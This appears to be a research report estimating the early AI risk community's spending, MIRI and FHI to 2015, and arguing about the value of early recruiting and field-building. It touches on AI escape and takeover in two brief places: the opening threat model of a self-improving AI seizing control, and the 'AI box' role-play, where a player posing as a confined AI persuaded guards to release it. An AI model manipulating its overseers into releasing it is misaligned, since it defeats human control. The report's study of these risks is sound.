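# Talent and field-building as the lasting return on early AI risk spending

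## Who made up the early AI risk community, and what did it spend?

The early AI risk community was a small network of philosophers, programmers, mathematicians and donors who worked, between 2000 and the end of 2015, on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University did most of this work. Some of the people they drew in later became researchers, joined safety teams (groups inside AI companies that try to make models safe, or test whether they are), gave out grants or founded organisations. The two organisations' spending also paid for ideas and for technical results (theorems, algorithms, formal statements of problems and experiments intended to make AI systems safer).

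People in the early AI risk community worried that an AI system that understood its own design could improve itself repeatedly until it was far more capable than the people who built it. Nothing in that process would ensure that the system's goals suited its makers. A system much more capable than humans and indifferent to them might kill them or take control of their future, and they might not get a second attempt. People who shared this concern therefore thought that safety work had to begin well before such systems existed, which in 2000 meant working on machines that nobody knew how to build.

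### The organisations

The first group was MIRI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and until 2006 the purpose on its tax return was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build a benevolent AI themselves. Their first projects toward that goal were a long design document called *Creating Friendly AI* and a programming language, Flare, which they launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the institute had become a public charity, could take tax-deductible gifts, and was starting to argue for Friendly AI to others in the field.

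The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and from 2006 ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference after the 2012 meeting, took its present name in February 2013 and turned mostly to mathematical research. It was still small, with eight employees listed on its 2014 tax return and thirteen on its 2015 return, both on Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

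FHI was an academic institute whose interests went beyond AI risk. The fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its long-serving researchers, who warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, the benefactor of what became the Oxford Martin School. FHI was planned to last three years, and in the early period it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members had discussed AI for years, but it was not a core part of their academic research.

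FHI turned more toward AI when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in 2009. The AI chapter outgrew the book and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. FHI therefore belonged only in part to the early AI risk community for its first five years or so. Sandberg remembers a staff of around 40, but FHI reached that size just before the pandemic, with later funding.

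The third organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), started at Cambridge University in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, was one of its co-founders. He also gave MIRI at least $500,000 over the years, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, and later became a grantmaker. AI was one part of CSER's broad remit.

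The community also had a looser fringe around these three. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, taught reasoning skills to people who often went on to care about AI risk. Much of the activity cost almost nothing. FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and LessWrong, the discussion forum that MIRI founded in 2009, grew out of it. Readers and commenters worked for free, so spending figures understate the effort.

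### MIRI's accounts

MIRI's spending is the easier of the two to trace because American charities must file a yearly return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists figures from these returns, starting in 2010, and the expenses total $6.2m by the end of 2015.

Part of that paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference on emerging technologies in general, not only AI risk. The extracted figures don't list the Summit's cost, but the institute's "program service" revenue is a usable proxy. A prospective donor who went through the institute's 2002 to 2009 returns in *SIAI* (2011) found that all of this revenue in those years came from the Summit, and that the event made a surplus in 2010. Staff also told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that the Summit earned slightly more than it cost. Program service revenue therefore slightly overstates the Summit's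 cost, at least while the Summit remained the main source of that revenue. It comes to $736,000 for 2010 to 2012, leaving about $5.5m of other spending over the six years.

An estimate staff gave GiveWell in February 2011 supports this. They put total expenses at about $500,000 a year. The 2010 return shows $645,000, but subtracting Summit revenue brings that down to $486,000. Staff were presumably leaving out the Summit, which paid for itself.

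The interview also gives some idea of how the institute spent its half a million dollars. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month; some fellows got a stipend of $1,500 a month, and others only room and board. At that rate the programme, which brought new people into the work, cost $180,000 a year, more than a third of the budget. In 2011 the institute was already spending heavily on field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or standing of people working on a problem rather than working on the problem itself.

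For the years before 2010 only fragments survive in usable form:

- From 2002 to 2004 the institute filed Form 990-EZ, the short return for small charities. (ProPublica gives the revenue limit for that form as $200,000.) It ended 2004 with about $32,000.
- The investor Peter Thiel offered to match gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and in 2007 he and two other donors, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, gave $323,000 between them.
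- The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The donor's review has the event free until 2008, but Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, was selling tickets at $50, which fits the review's own finding that programme revenue began in 2007.
- In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803. This was a loss and not spending, but it came to something like a quarter of a year's budget.

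A reasonable estimate from these fragments, excluding the Summit, is $50,000 to $100,000 a year for 2000–2005 and $300,000 to $500,000 a year for 2006–2009. These figures could be off by half in any single year. Such errors would have little effect on the overall total, since the whole decade comes to perhaps $1.5m to $2.6m.

### FHI's accounts

FHI has no public return like MIRI's, so its spending has to be estimated from its income. Sandberg lists £1.3m from the Martin School for 2006–2012, another £1.2m from the School for 2012–2014 to study future technologies, £0.9m from the reinsurance company Amlin for 2013–2016, and £760,000 from private donors before 2016. These total about £4.2m, or $6.7m at about $1.60 to the pound.

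Much of that money had nothing to do with AI. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers who rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together, a project Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit. The second Martin School grant covered AI risk, but the same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which is a different subject from AI risk. In the early years researchers wrote on less relevant topics just to bring in funding.

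In other respects, the list understates funding. It omits the European grant for the human enhancement project, and Sandberg does not give the size of that grant. It also tails off in 2015, although he reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after *Superintelligence*.

### The years side by side

The table shows spending at the two institutes in thousands of dollars, excluding Amlin. The FHI column spreads the first Martin School grant evenly over 2006–2011, the later one over 2012–2014, and the private gifts over 2006–2015, then carries the 2014 level into 2015. FHI's actual spending was less even, so the column is a good guide to the overall level but not to year-to-year changes.

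| Period | MIRI, all expenses | Summit (revenue as proxy) | MIRI without Summit | FHI without Amlin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005, per year | – | – | 50–100 (estimate) | – | 50–100 |
| 2006–2009, per year | – | – | 300–500 (estimate) | 470 | 770–970 |
| 2010 | 645 | 159 | 486 | 470 | 960 |
| 2011 | 956 | 282 | 674 | 470 | 1,140 |
| 2012 | 1,314 | 295 | 1,019 | 760 | 1,780 |
| 2013 | 702 | none | 702 | 760 | 1,460 |
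| 2014 | 948 | none | 948 | 760 | 1,710 |
| 2015 | 1,653 | none | 1,653 | 760 | 2,410 |

In 2014 MIRI classed $419,000 of its expenses as programme spending and $481,000 as management, including $108,000 in legal fees. In 2015 programme spending rose to $980,000 out of $1.65m. Spending on conferences and meetings rose the most, from $21,000 to $310,000, in the year that MIRI hosted six summer workshops and sponsored a three-week fellows programme. The returns put all of this under research. MIRI's stated research goals for both years were to produce more technical work and to recruit more technical researchers, and the accounts don't cleanly separate spending on the two.

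An outside estimate provides a check on the last two rows. Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), put spending on AI safety at $1.75m in 2014, $3.3m in 2015 and $6.6m in 2016. He counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and for those only partly focused on it, he estimated the share from their lists of projects. He found that almost all of the work in 2014 took place at FHI and MIRI. Subtracting MIRI's $0.95m from his 2014 total leaves $0.8m for FHI, against $0.76m in the table. Both methods are too rough to expect agreement this close, but it does suggest that the table has the right order of magnitude.

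Farquhar's figure for 2015 is about $0.9m higher than the table's. He attributes most of that year's growth to MIRI and to the first researchers working on safety inside companies. His company figures are, by his own account, very rough. He talked to some of the researchers, guessed how much of their time went on safety, and counted $300,000 for each full-time person, including overheads and computing, so $0.9m represents three people. The same rate inflates the apparent growth in 2016, when several researchers left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each could cost about ten times as much in his estimates after moving, while doing much the same work. He also left out mainstream computer science, such as research on verifying that software behaves as its designers intend, some of which may have been relevant.

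The figure "a few million dollars a year" fits only 2015. Between 2011 and 2014, the two institutes spent between one and two million dollars a year on everything in the table. From 2006 to 2010, they spent somewhat less than a million a year, and a large part of FHI's share went to subjects other than AI. In the first six years, annual spending was about the cost of one or two modest salaries. Multiplying a few million dollars by fifteen years therefore overstates the total several times over and makes whatever the spending achieved look less cost-effective than it was.

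### A cumulative total

The last column adds up to between $12.8m and $13.9m over the sixteen years. About $13m is a reasonable central figure for early spending, which here covers what the community spent before the end of 2015 and excludes later grants to the same organisations.

The range around the central total is wide, and its width depends more on what is counted than on gaps in the records. A strict count gives about $8.5m. It uses the low estimate for MIRI's first decade, leaves out FHI before 2012 and includes half of FHI's income after that. A generous count gives about $18m. It puts back the Summit and Amlin's money up to 2015, and adds the company researchers of 2015 and the $920,000 that CFAR spent that year. Including CSER, the European grant and CFAR's earlier years might bring it to $20m. The central total leaves out CSER. AI Impacts lists almost no AI safety work outside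 FHI and MIRI in 2014, so the omission is probably small, though it would matter more in a total for existential risk as a whole.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tallinn also co-founded, awarded its first round of research grants in 2015. The total excludes these grants, although FHI's researchers alone received $1.8m, more than MIRI spent that year. The main reason is that most of the money paid for work after the period closed. Universities take months to release grant money, and Farquhar assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He flags this as a significant assumption, and some recipients surely started sooner.

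There is also a reason of principle not to count the grants as a cost. They came after *Superintelligence* and after a conference in Puerto Rico that FLI and MIRI organised together in early 2015. If that earlier work helped persuade the donors, the grant round is partly a result of the early spending, and adding it to the costs would make that spending look less effective because it had succeeded. Counting the grants as a return, however, requires arguing that the donors would not have given anyway.

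### Who gets the credit

The same difficulty comes up with people, and more often. The relevant careers mostly unfolded after 2015, on salaries that other donors and companies paid. This report therefore counts two groups separately. Direct alumni worked for an early organisation, received its funding or attended one of its programmes before the end of 2015. Second-generation entrants joined later through the community's writings, alumni or successor organisations. The report counts what later money bought as a return on early spending only if there is an argument connecting the two.

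Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011, is a direct alumnus. A young researcher who joined FHI's Research Scholars Programme when it opened in 2018 is a second-generation entrant, even if the two worked near each other.

Without such a rule, the later sums would far outweigh the early ones. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was more than three times all the earlier income on Sandberg's list. MIRI spent $6.05m in 2019, nearly as much as in the six years to 2015 combined. Early donors could fairly say that without them there would have been no institute to receive these grants. Open Philanthropy could just as fairly say that without its money the institutes could not have hired on that scale. If both take full credit for the resulting researchers, those researchers are counted twice.

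The return on the spending is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a direct alumnus, this means asking whether he or she would have come to the problem anyway and, if so, how much later. For a second-generation entrant, it also means asking whether the book, teacher or organisation that brought the person in would have existed without the $13m.

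## Why might recruiting people early be worth more than doing research early?

A donor in 2005 or 2010 could spend the same money on a year of someone's AI safety work or on finding people who would do such work later. MIRI did both. The best-known written arguments for putting recruitment first date from 2012 and 2014, too late to have motivated most of the early spending, but they do explain why it might have been worthwhile.

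### Ord's argument about timing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, gave a full version of the argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He assumed that work on existential risk would go on for decades, and asked which kinds of work do more good early and which do more late.

He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, and then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she would have chosen better if she had waited. So, other things being equal, a year of work is worth more the later it comes.

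Ord gives four reasons why other things aren't equal:

- Course-setting means working out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes, because people waste less work before it.
- Self-improvement is any lasting gain in ability that costs little to keep up. A student takes a degree at the start of a career because that leaves more years in which to use it. An organisation can gain in the same way by running better, or by lowering the risk that it collapses.
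- Growth is work that produces more work later. Ord's main example is movement building, where recruits go on to recruit others. He thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and some research may be like that, so that extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

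Only serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, favours doing the research itself early, and Ord was less sure of it than of the other considerations. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which is too short a time to justify starting decades ahead.

Recruiting people early suffers less than early research from our difficulty in foreseeing which problems will matter, because people can move to whatever turns out to be important. The same is true of building up money, influence or skill. A proof about the wrong kind of machine may be worth little, but the mathematician who wrote it can start studying the right kind.

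The argument also depends on the risk being far off, and in 2014 Ord had reason to think it was. FHI had recently surveyed 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among the leading AI researchers in the group was 2050. By those estimates, most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

Ord then put rough numbers on the two effects. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to later research, early recruiting would be worth a hundred times as much as early research. Ord did not multiply the figures himself and did not base either one on data or a model, so the direction of his argument is much better supported than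 the size of the advantage.

### The multiplier argument

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on nearsightedness. Matt Wage made it in *The haste consideration* (2012), which he addressed to people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where money and careers do the most good. He guessed that most people, if they were strategic about it, could in less than two years persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to join. If the recruiter then did nothing more for the cause, the recruit's career would make up for the one the recruiter gave up, so two years of persuasion would do as much good as the rest of the recruiter's working life would have. Wage notes that this assumes the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

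This is now usually called the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a plainer version. Someone with a little time to spare can spend it on research, or on getting an equally talented friend to do research for a whole career. Recruiting the friend almost doubles what the recruiter achieves in a lifetime. Coefficient Giving calls field-building "capacity-building", and the author's team gave away more than $150m in 2025.

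The author points out that the argument depends on two premises, one about how good the recruiter's own work would have been and one about how easily recruiters can persuade people as talented as themselves. In most of the post, the author defends the second premise, largely with surveys of what influenced people's careers, but admits to having no rigorous method of comparison for the first.

For the years before 2015, part of the case for recruiting is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which research will be useful. If research in 2005 was worth a tenth as much as research in 2020, someone who recruited instead of doing research gave up little, and even a poor recruiter could have contributed more that way. But persuading people to join the field was probably harder then than it is now, because recruiters had very few jobs to offer.

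### An illustrative sum

The following example combines the two arguments, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of what MIRI or FHI achieved. Suppose a budget pays for ten researcher-years in the late 2000s. At the $36,000 a year that MIRI paid Anna Salamon, this costs $360,000, the same as two years of MIRI's visiting fellows programme. At Ord's discount, which values early research at a tenth of later research, those ten years are worth one later researcher-year.

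Suppose the money instead goes to recruiting and brings in five people who could each work on the problem for 15 years, a total of 75 researcher-years. If dropout removes half of this work, 37.5 researcher-years remain. If 30% of that would not have happened otherwise, recruiting has added 11.25 researcher-years, compared with one from funding research directly.

An early donor would have known least about the 30% counterfactual share, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Recruiting breaks even at a share of 1 in 37.5, or about 2.7%, so the donor could have overestimated the share by a factor of ten and still been right to recruit.

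Most of that margin comes from Ord's discount. Without it, the ten years of early research count as a full ten, recruiting is ahead by only 11.25 to 10, and the break-even share rises to about 27%. The choice is therefore close if early research was nearly as useful as later research.

Recruitment may only start careers sooner. If all five people would otherwise have come to the problem two years later, the gain is ten researcher-years, or five after dropout, which is still more than the one researcher-year from doing the research. But the added years come at the start of each career, when Ord's discount applies. Counting them at a tenth as well cuts the gain to half a researcher-year, less than the research would have given. Defending the higher figure requires arguing that the head start paid off later, for example because these people were already experienced when the field began to grow.

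The calculation leaves out the cost of later salaries. Other donors and companies would pay for most of the 15 years, and if they could have hired someone just as good with the same money, equally good work would have happened without the recruit. The 30% has to allow for that too. The calculation also leaves out everyone the five go on to recruit, which would raise the estimate.

### Objections and replies

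A movement that only recruits has little to offer the people who join. One commenter on a cross-post of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay wrote that interesting research attracts people interested in that research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. The commenter added that people learn things from hands-on work that they can't learn from theorising.

Ord accepts most of this. He grants that early research might show whether a risk is credible, win enough academic respect to bring in many more researchers, and help with fundraising. He also thought it would be extremely difficult to keep a movement going if its work stayed too abstract for long. In his view, these are reasons to do research for its effect on growth and course-setting, so they don't undermine his argument. In an earlier discussion, which Brian Tomasik quotes in *The Haste Consideration,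 Revisited*, Ord suggested that an organisation might spend perhaps half its time on the work it exists to do, because more people would then join.

If some recruits come because of the research, part of their value should be credited to the ten researcher-years in the calculation, and the two uses of the money no longer compete. The number of people early research did attract can't be worked out from the theory.

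Tomasik's own objection is that growth levels off. He imagines a quantity that roughly doubles each period at first and then settles at 50. Starting one period further along looks like a 100% return over the first few periods. Over all 23 periods, however, it raises the total from 884 to 933, a return of 5.5%, because growth happens sooner but stops at the same level. He also finds it implausible that an activist in 1975, in a movement growing by 50% a year, should have thought a year's work worth nearly 200,000 times a year's work in 2005.

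Experience in effective altruism supports him. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a post written nine years after Wage's essay, reports that the movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. It describes similar patterns in AI safety. Individual recruiters also do worse over time, because close friends are easier to persuade than friends of friends. The post suggests that the best amount of time for some students to spend on recruiting might be one month.

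This weakens the case for hurrying more than the case for recruiting. Tomasik notes that advanced AI might permanently lock in a society's values. The size of the movement at that point would then matter most, and a year's head start would be worth a good deal if the movement were still growing fast. He also accepts that some activism decides whether a concern takes hold at all. Either could have been true of the early AI risk community, or it could have resembled the modern animal-rights movement, which Tomasik presumes would have emerged without the philosopher Peter Singer, perhaps slightly smaller or a few years later.

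Fast growth can also do harm. Ord warned that it might lower the quality of a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. The Coefficient Giving author adds that recruiters can misrepresent the ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make things worse. The author cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor who went to prison for fraud, as an example of substantial harm. The author's best guess is that the good has still outweighed the harm.

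A recruit who makes AI more powerful without making it safer is worse than one who leaves, because the field loses only the work of someone who leaves, whereas this recruit's work might do harm. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of recruiting people to work on existential risk, then such recruiting has probably done net harm so far. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the whole movement of people worried about catastrophe as a benefit.

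Another reply was that a programme can improve the balance between safety and capabilities work even if half its recruits make AI more capable. With 10,000 people making AI more capable and 1,000 making it safer, adding 500 to each side changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the better ratio may not make up for the harm if the extra people also make dangerous systems arrive sooner, and one recruit who founds a company can have far more effect than 500 employees. The objection is therefore more serious for the early community, which recruited few people when the field was young, than for a large training programme today.

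Other recruits stay but don't change their minds. According to the nine-years-later post, people in effective altruism kept the habits and priorities they had joined with, even after the movement's leaders had moved on. This weakens Ord's reason for preferring people to research. Someone recruited to do mathematics about self-improving AI is a general-purpose resource only if they will switch to other work when it matters more.

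A commenter answered with a calculation in which a year of recruiting produces two years of work by others. The recruiter later finds a cause ten times as valuable, and only a quarter of the recruits follow, leaving six months of work. Those six months are worth five years on the old cause, more than the original two. The author accepted that this changed the comparison, but replied that in practice recruits revise their views very little, and that recruiters harden their own opinions and lose time for thinking. Both could be right, since the calculation needs only a quarter of recruits to move. If 5% moved, recruiting would be worth one year on the old cause, the same as direct work.

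Another worry is that everyone will recruit and nobody will do the research. Ord compared a young movement to Google, whose founders were right to spend some of their time hiring, and even hiring people to hire. Unlike in a pyramid scheme, nobody in such a chain lives off the people below, but someone eventually has to do the direct work. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague at FHI, calls it obvious that movement building can't always be more valuable than direct work. Ord suggests that career advice might move over the decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work. That is reasonable if people know roughly when to switch.

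### What changes if time is short

Nobody in 2015 knew when to switch from recruiting to research, and Cotton-Barratt used this uncertainty to argue for some early research in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If human-level AI came soon, which he defined as within 20 years, only people already working on safety or joining soon could help. If it came 20 to 70 years later, many others would have had a chance to help.

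He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. An extra unit of work then adds less the more work there will be in all. This gives a formula for the value of work aimed at AI arriving soon, relative to work aimed at AI arriving later:

value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

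Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total resources it will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from FHI researchers, and the medians of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, although the researchers thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

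That model ignores growth. In a second model, work leads to more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the danger arrives. The value of adding work then depends on how much each case has already received. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions, and warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the result.

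In a postscript to his essay, Ord called this a major additional reason for early research and said the effect could be large. After the exchange, he thought the early years should go mostly to recruitment, with some research as a hedge.

Ord now expects a shorter wait. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, but he is very unsure of it, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he gave the same median and would not rule out a wait of nine months.

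Ord lists founding a field, building a movement and training students among the activities that can bring large benefits after some years. He thinks quicker options would beat most of them if only the next three years counted. But a deadline that might come early reduces the value of slow projects less than people expect. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within that time is about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Direct work done now has the advantage that safety is probably more neglected than it will be later. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

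Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, makes a similar distinction. Money and people have time to compound if AI takes longer, and effective altruism has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, outreach to students is worth much less, and people who can already do direct work probably have more influence. Commenters on the Coefficient Giving post disagreed about how long recruits take to become useful. One had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another feared that about half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research.

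In the illustrative calculation, a shorter wait reduces the value of recruiting and increases the value of research. If each recruit has T years, recruiting adds 5 × T × 0.5 × 0.3 researcher-years, or 0.75T. Research done close to the danger isn't discounted, so its ten researcher-years count in full. Recruiting then needs more than 13 years to add more than research does, and Ord's median leaves 12. With three years left, recruiting adds 2.25 researcher-years, or 4.5 if nobody drops out, compared with ten from research.

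Someone recruited to work on AI risk in 2008 has already had 18 years to do so, and someone recruited at the end of 2015 has had almost 11. Short timelines in 2026 are therefore a reason to be more careful about recruiting now, but they take little away from what early recruiting could have achieved.

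## How did the early community find and train people?

MIRI started a summer internship programme in 2008, eight years after Yudkowsky began running a mailing list. FHI opened a training scheme for young researchers in 2018, more than eleven years after it began blogging. Without such programmes, a newcomer usually had to come across the subject online, read a great deal and write to somebody.

### Forums, essays and a Harry Potter story

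The mailing list SL4 started in February 2000, five months before MIRI. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about the future. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The list cost almost nothing. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a 2002 announcement of an online chat, Yudkowsky thanked another transhumanist group for the use of its server and warned that the list was usually for advanced topics rather than going over the basics again.

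That preference favoured people who already knew the subject and enjoyed arguing about it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, posted his *SIAI critique* there, objecting that MIRI's guidelines for safe AI rested on an inadequate model of intelligence, and MIRI wrote a reply. Two people from this circle later joined the staff. Michael Anissimov volunteered for two years before MIRI made him advocacy director in 2004. Carl Shulman played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments in 2005, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer into letting it out. Yudkowsky succeeded, as he had twice in 2002. By 2011 Shulman was helping MIRI get its ideas into academic journals.

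MIRI's advice to applicants probably discouraged some people from applying. In a guide for would-be programmers from about 2002, Yudkowsky warned that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough to build Friendly AI. Readers were still complaining about the guide in the comments on Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). One said it had smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us". Another had concluded that MIRI only wanted donors and programmers, but was now applying after hearing otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that the guide described the final team who would build the AI, not everyone MIRI might employ, and that it needed updating. He added that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar could cooperate with many more kinds of people than he could.

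According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4 in April 2003 saying that MIRI most needed an executive director and bright programmers, and he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. MIRI found its director, Tyler Emerson, within a year, but the book took twelve years.

Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on probability, bias and AI, now usually called the Sequences. Most of them first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that FHI had started in 2006. He later explained that after a few years of failing to get people involved, he had decided they needed the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. This was the reverse of SL4's policy, and he thought it worked, because MIRI grew faster afterwards and attracted more interesting people. In *Penguicon & Blook* he set himself a deadline of August 2008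 for the series, after which he would turn to shorter posts and the book. He finished the series in April 2009, and the essays had been free online for years when the book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in March 2015.

LessWrong, which opened in February 2009, let readers write their own posts. By August 2011 it had more than 100,000 visitors a month, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), and local groups met in London, New York, Paris and more than twenty other places. Many of MIRI's visiting fellows first heard of the institute on LessWrong. The forum selected for people who would read thousands of words about decision theory in their spare time, a rare taste but perhaps a useful one in a field with no textbooks. Very few readers became more involved, and only fifteen came when MIRI invited LessWrong users to California in the summer of 2009.

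Yudkowsky's other recruiting text was the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published chapter by chapter between February 2010 and March 2015. It retells the Harry Potter story with a hero who studies magic scientifically, and it reached people who would never have subscribed to a mailing list about superintelligence. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first encountered the institute through the novel. The main cost of all this writing was Yudkowsky's salary.

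### Conferences

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) urged SL4 subscribers to book quickly because seats were apparently going fast. MIRI did not yet run the event. When the blog Fight Aging! credited MIRI as the main force behind it, Emerson wrote in to say that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the organiser and MIRI was one of two co-sponsors (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). Emerson also said that Peter Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

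MIRI ran the later Summits itself, in the Bay Area in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2012 and in New York in 2009 and 2011. By 2011, about 1,000 people attended each year. Well-known speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Anyone could buy a ticket, so the audience was interested in future technology but not necessarily in AI risk.

The speakers at the Singularity Summit may have been the more valuable recruits. In its plan, MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) named three who had gone on to do work relevant to its mission: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. But Holden Karnofsky, who interviewed MIRI's staff for GiveWell in 2011, noted that although many distinguished people spoke at the Summit, few endorsed MIRI's mission or its ability to carry it out.

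FHI's meetings were more academic. Its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks accompanied a book of essays on the same subject, and AI was one topic among several. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and contributed to the book. Participants at an accompanying workshop completed a survey on how likely they thought each kind of disaster was. Sandberg considers the conference an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks. Most members of that community worked on something other than AI.

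FHI held two Winter Intelligence conferences on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk at the first, in January 2011. The second took place in December 2012 alongside AGI-12, a conference Oxford was hosting for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can do). This gave FHI a chance to raise its concerns with them. Staff from FHI and MIRI met afterwards to discuss future plans. In September 2013 FHI hosted another conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, gave the keynote.

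By January 2015 the community was trying to win over people who were already prominent. FLI invited leading AI researchers and academics to a four-day meeting in Puerto Rico, along with Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares from MIRI. FHI also took part. One summary in the *Timeline* lists MIRI as a co-organiser, but its detailed entry and Sandberg's history name only FLI. Soares later described the meeting as a turning point in academics' willingness to take the risk seriously. A professor persuaded there could bring in students and colleagues, whom MIRI had previously had to look for one at a time.

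### Fellows, camps and workshops

Some of MIRI's early training taught people to build general AI rather than to make it safe. In July 2008 MIRI helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, under Ben Goertzel, MIRI's director of research. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer. Goertzel continued with the project at MIRI until 2010. He came to reject MIRI's main reason for worrying about general AI, and in October 2010 he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

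The visiting fellows programme was closer to MIRI's purpose. The fifteen LessWrong readers who came in 2009 shared a house in Santa Clara. One was a software developer from Sweden who used his holiday to attend and had worried he would not be talented enough. He described spending five weeks working on the Summit's website, helping with a forecasting tool, co-writing papers with Shulman and others, reading and playing games. He came back that winter and looked for a programming job nearby so he could donate some of his salary and take part in more projects.

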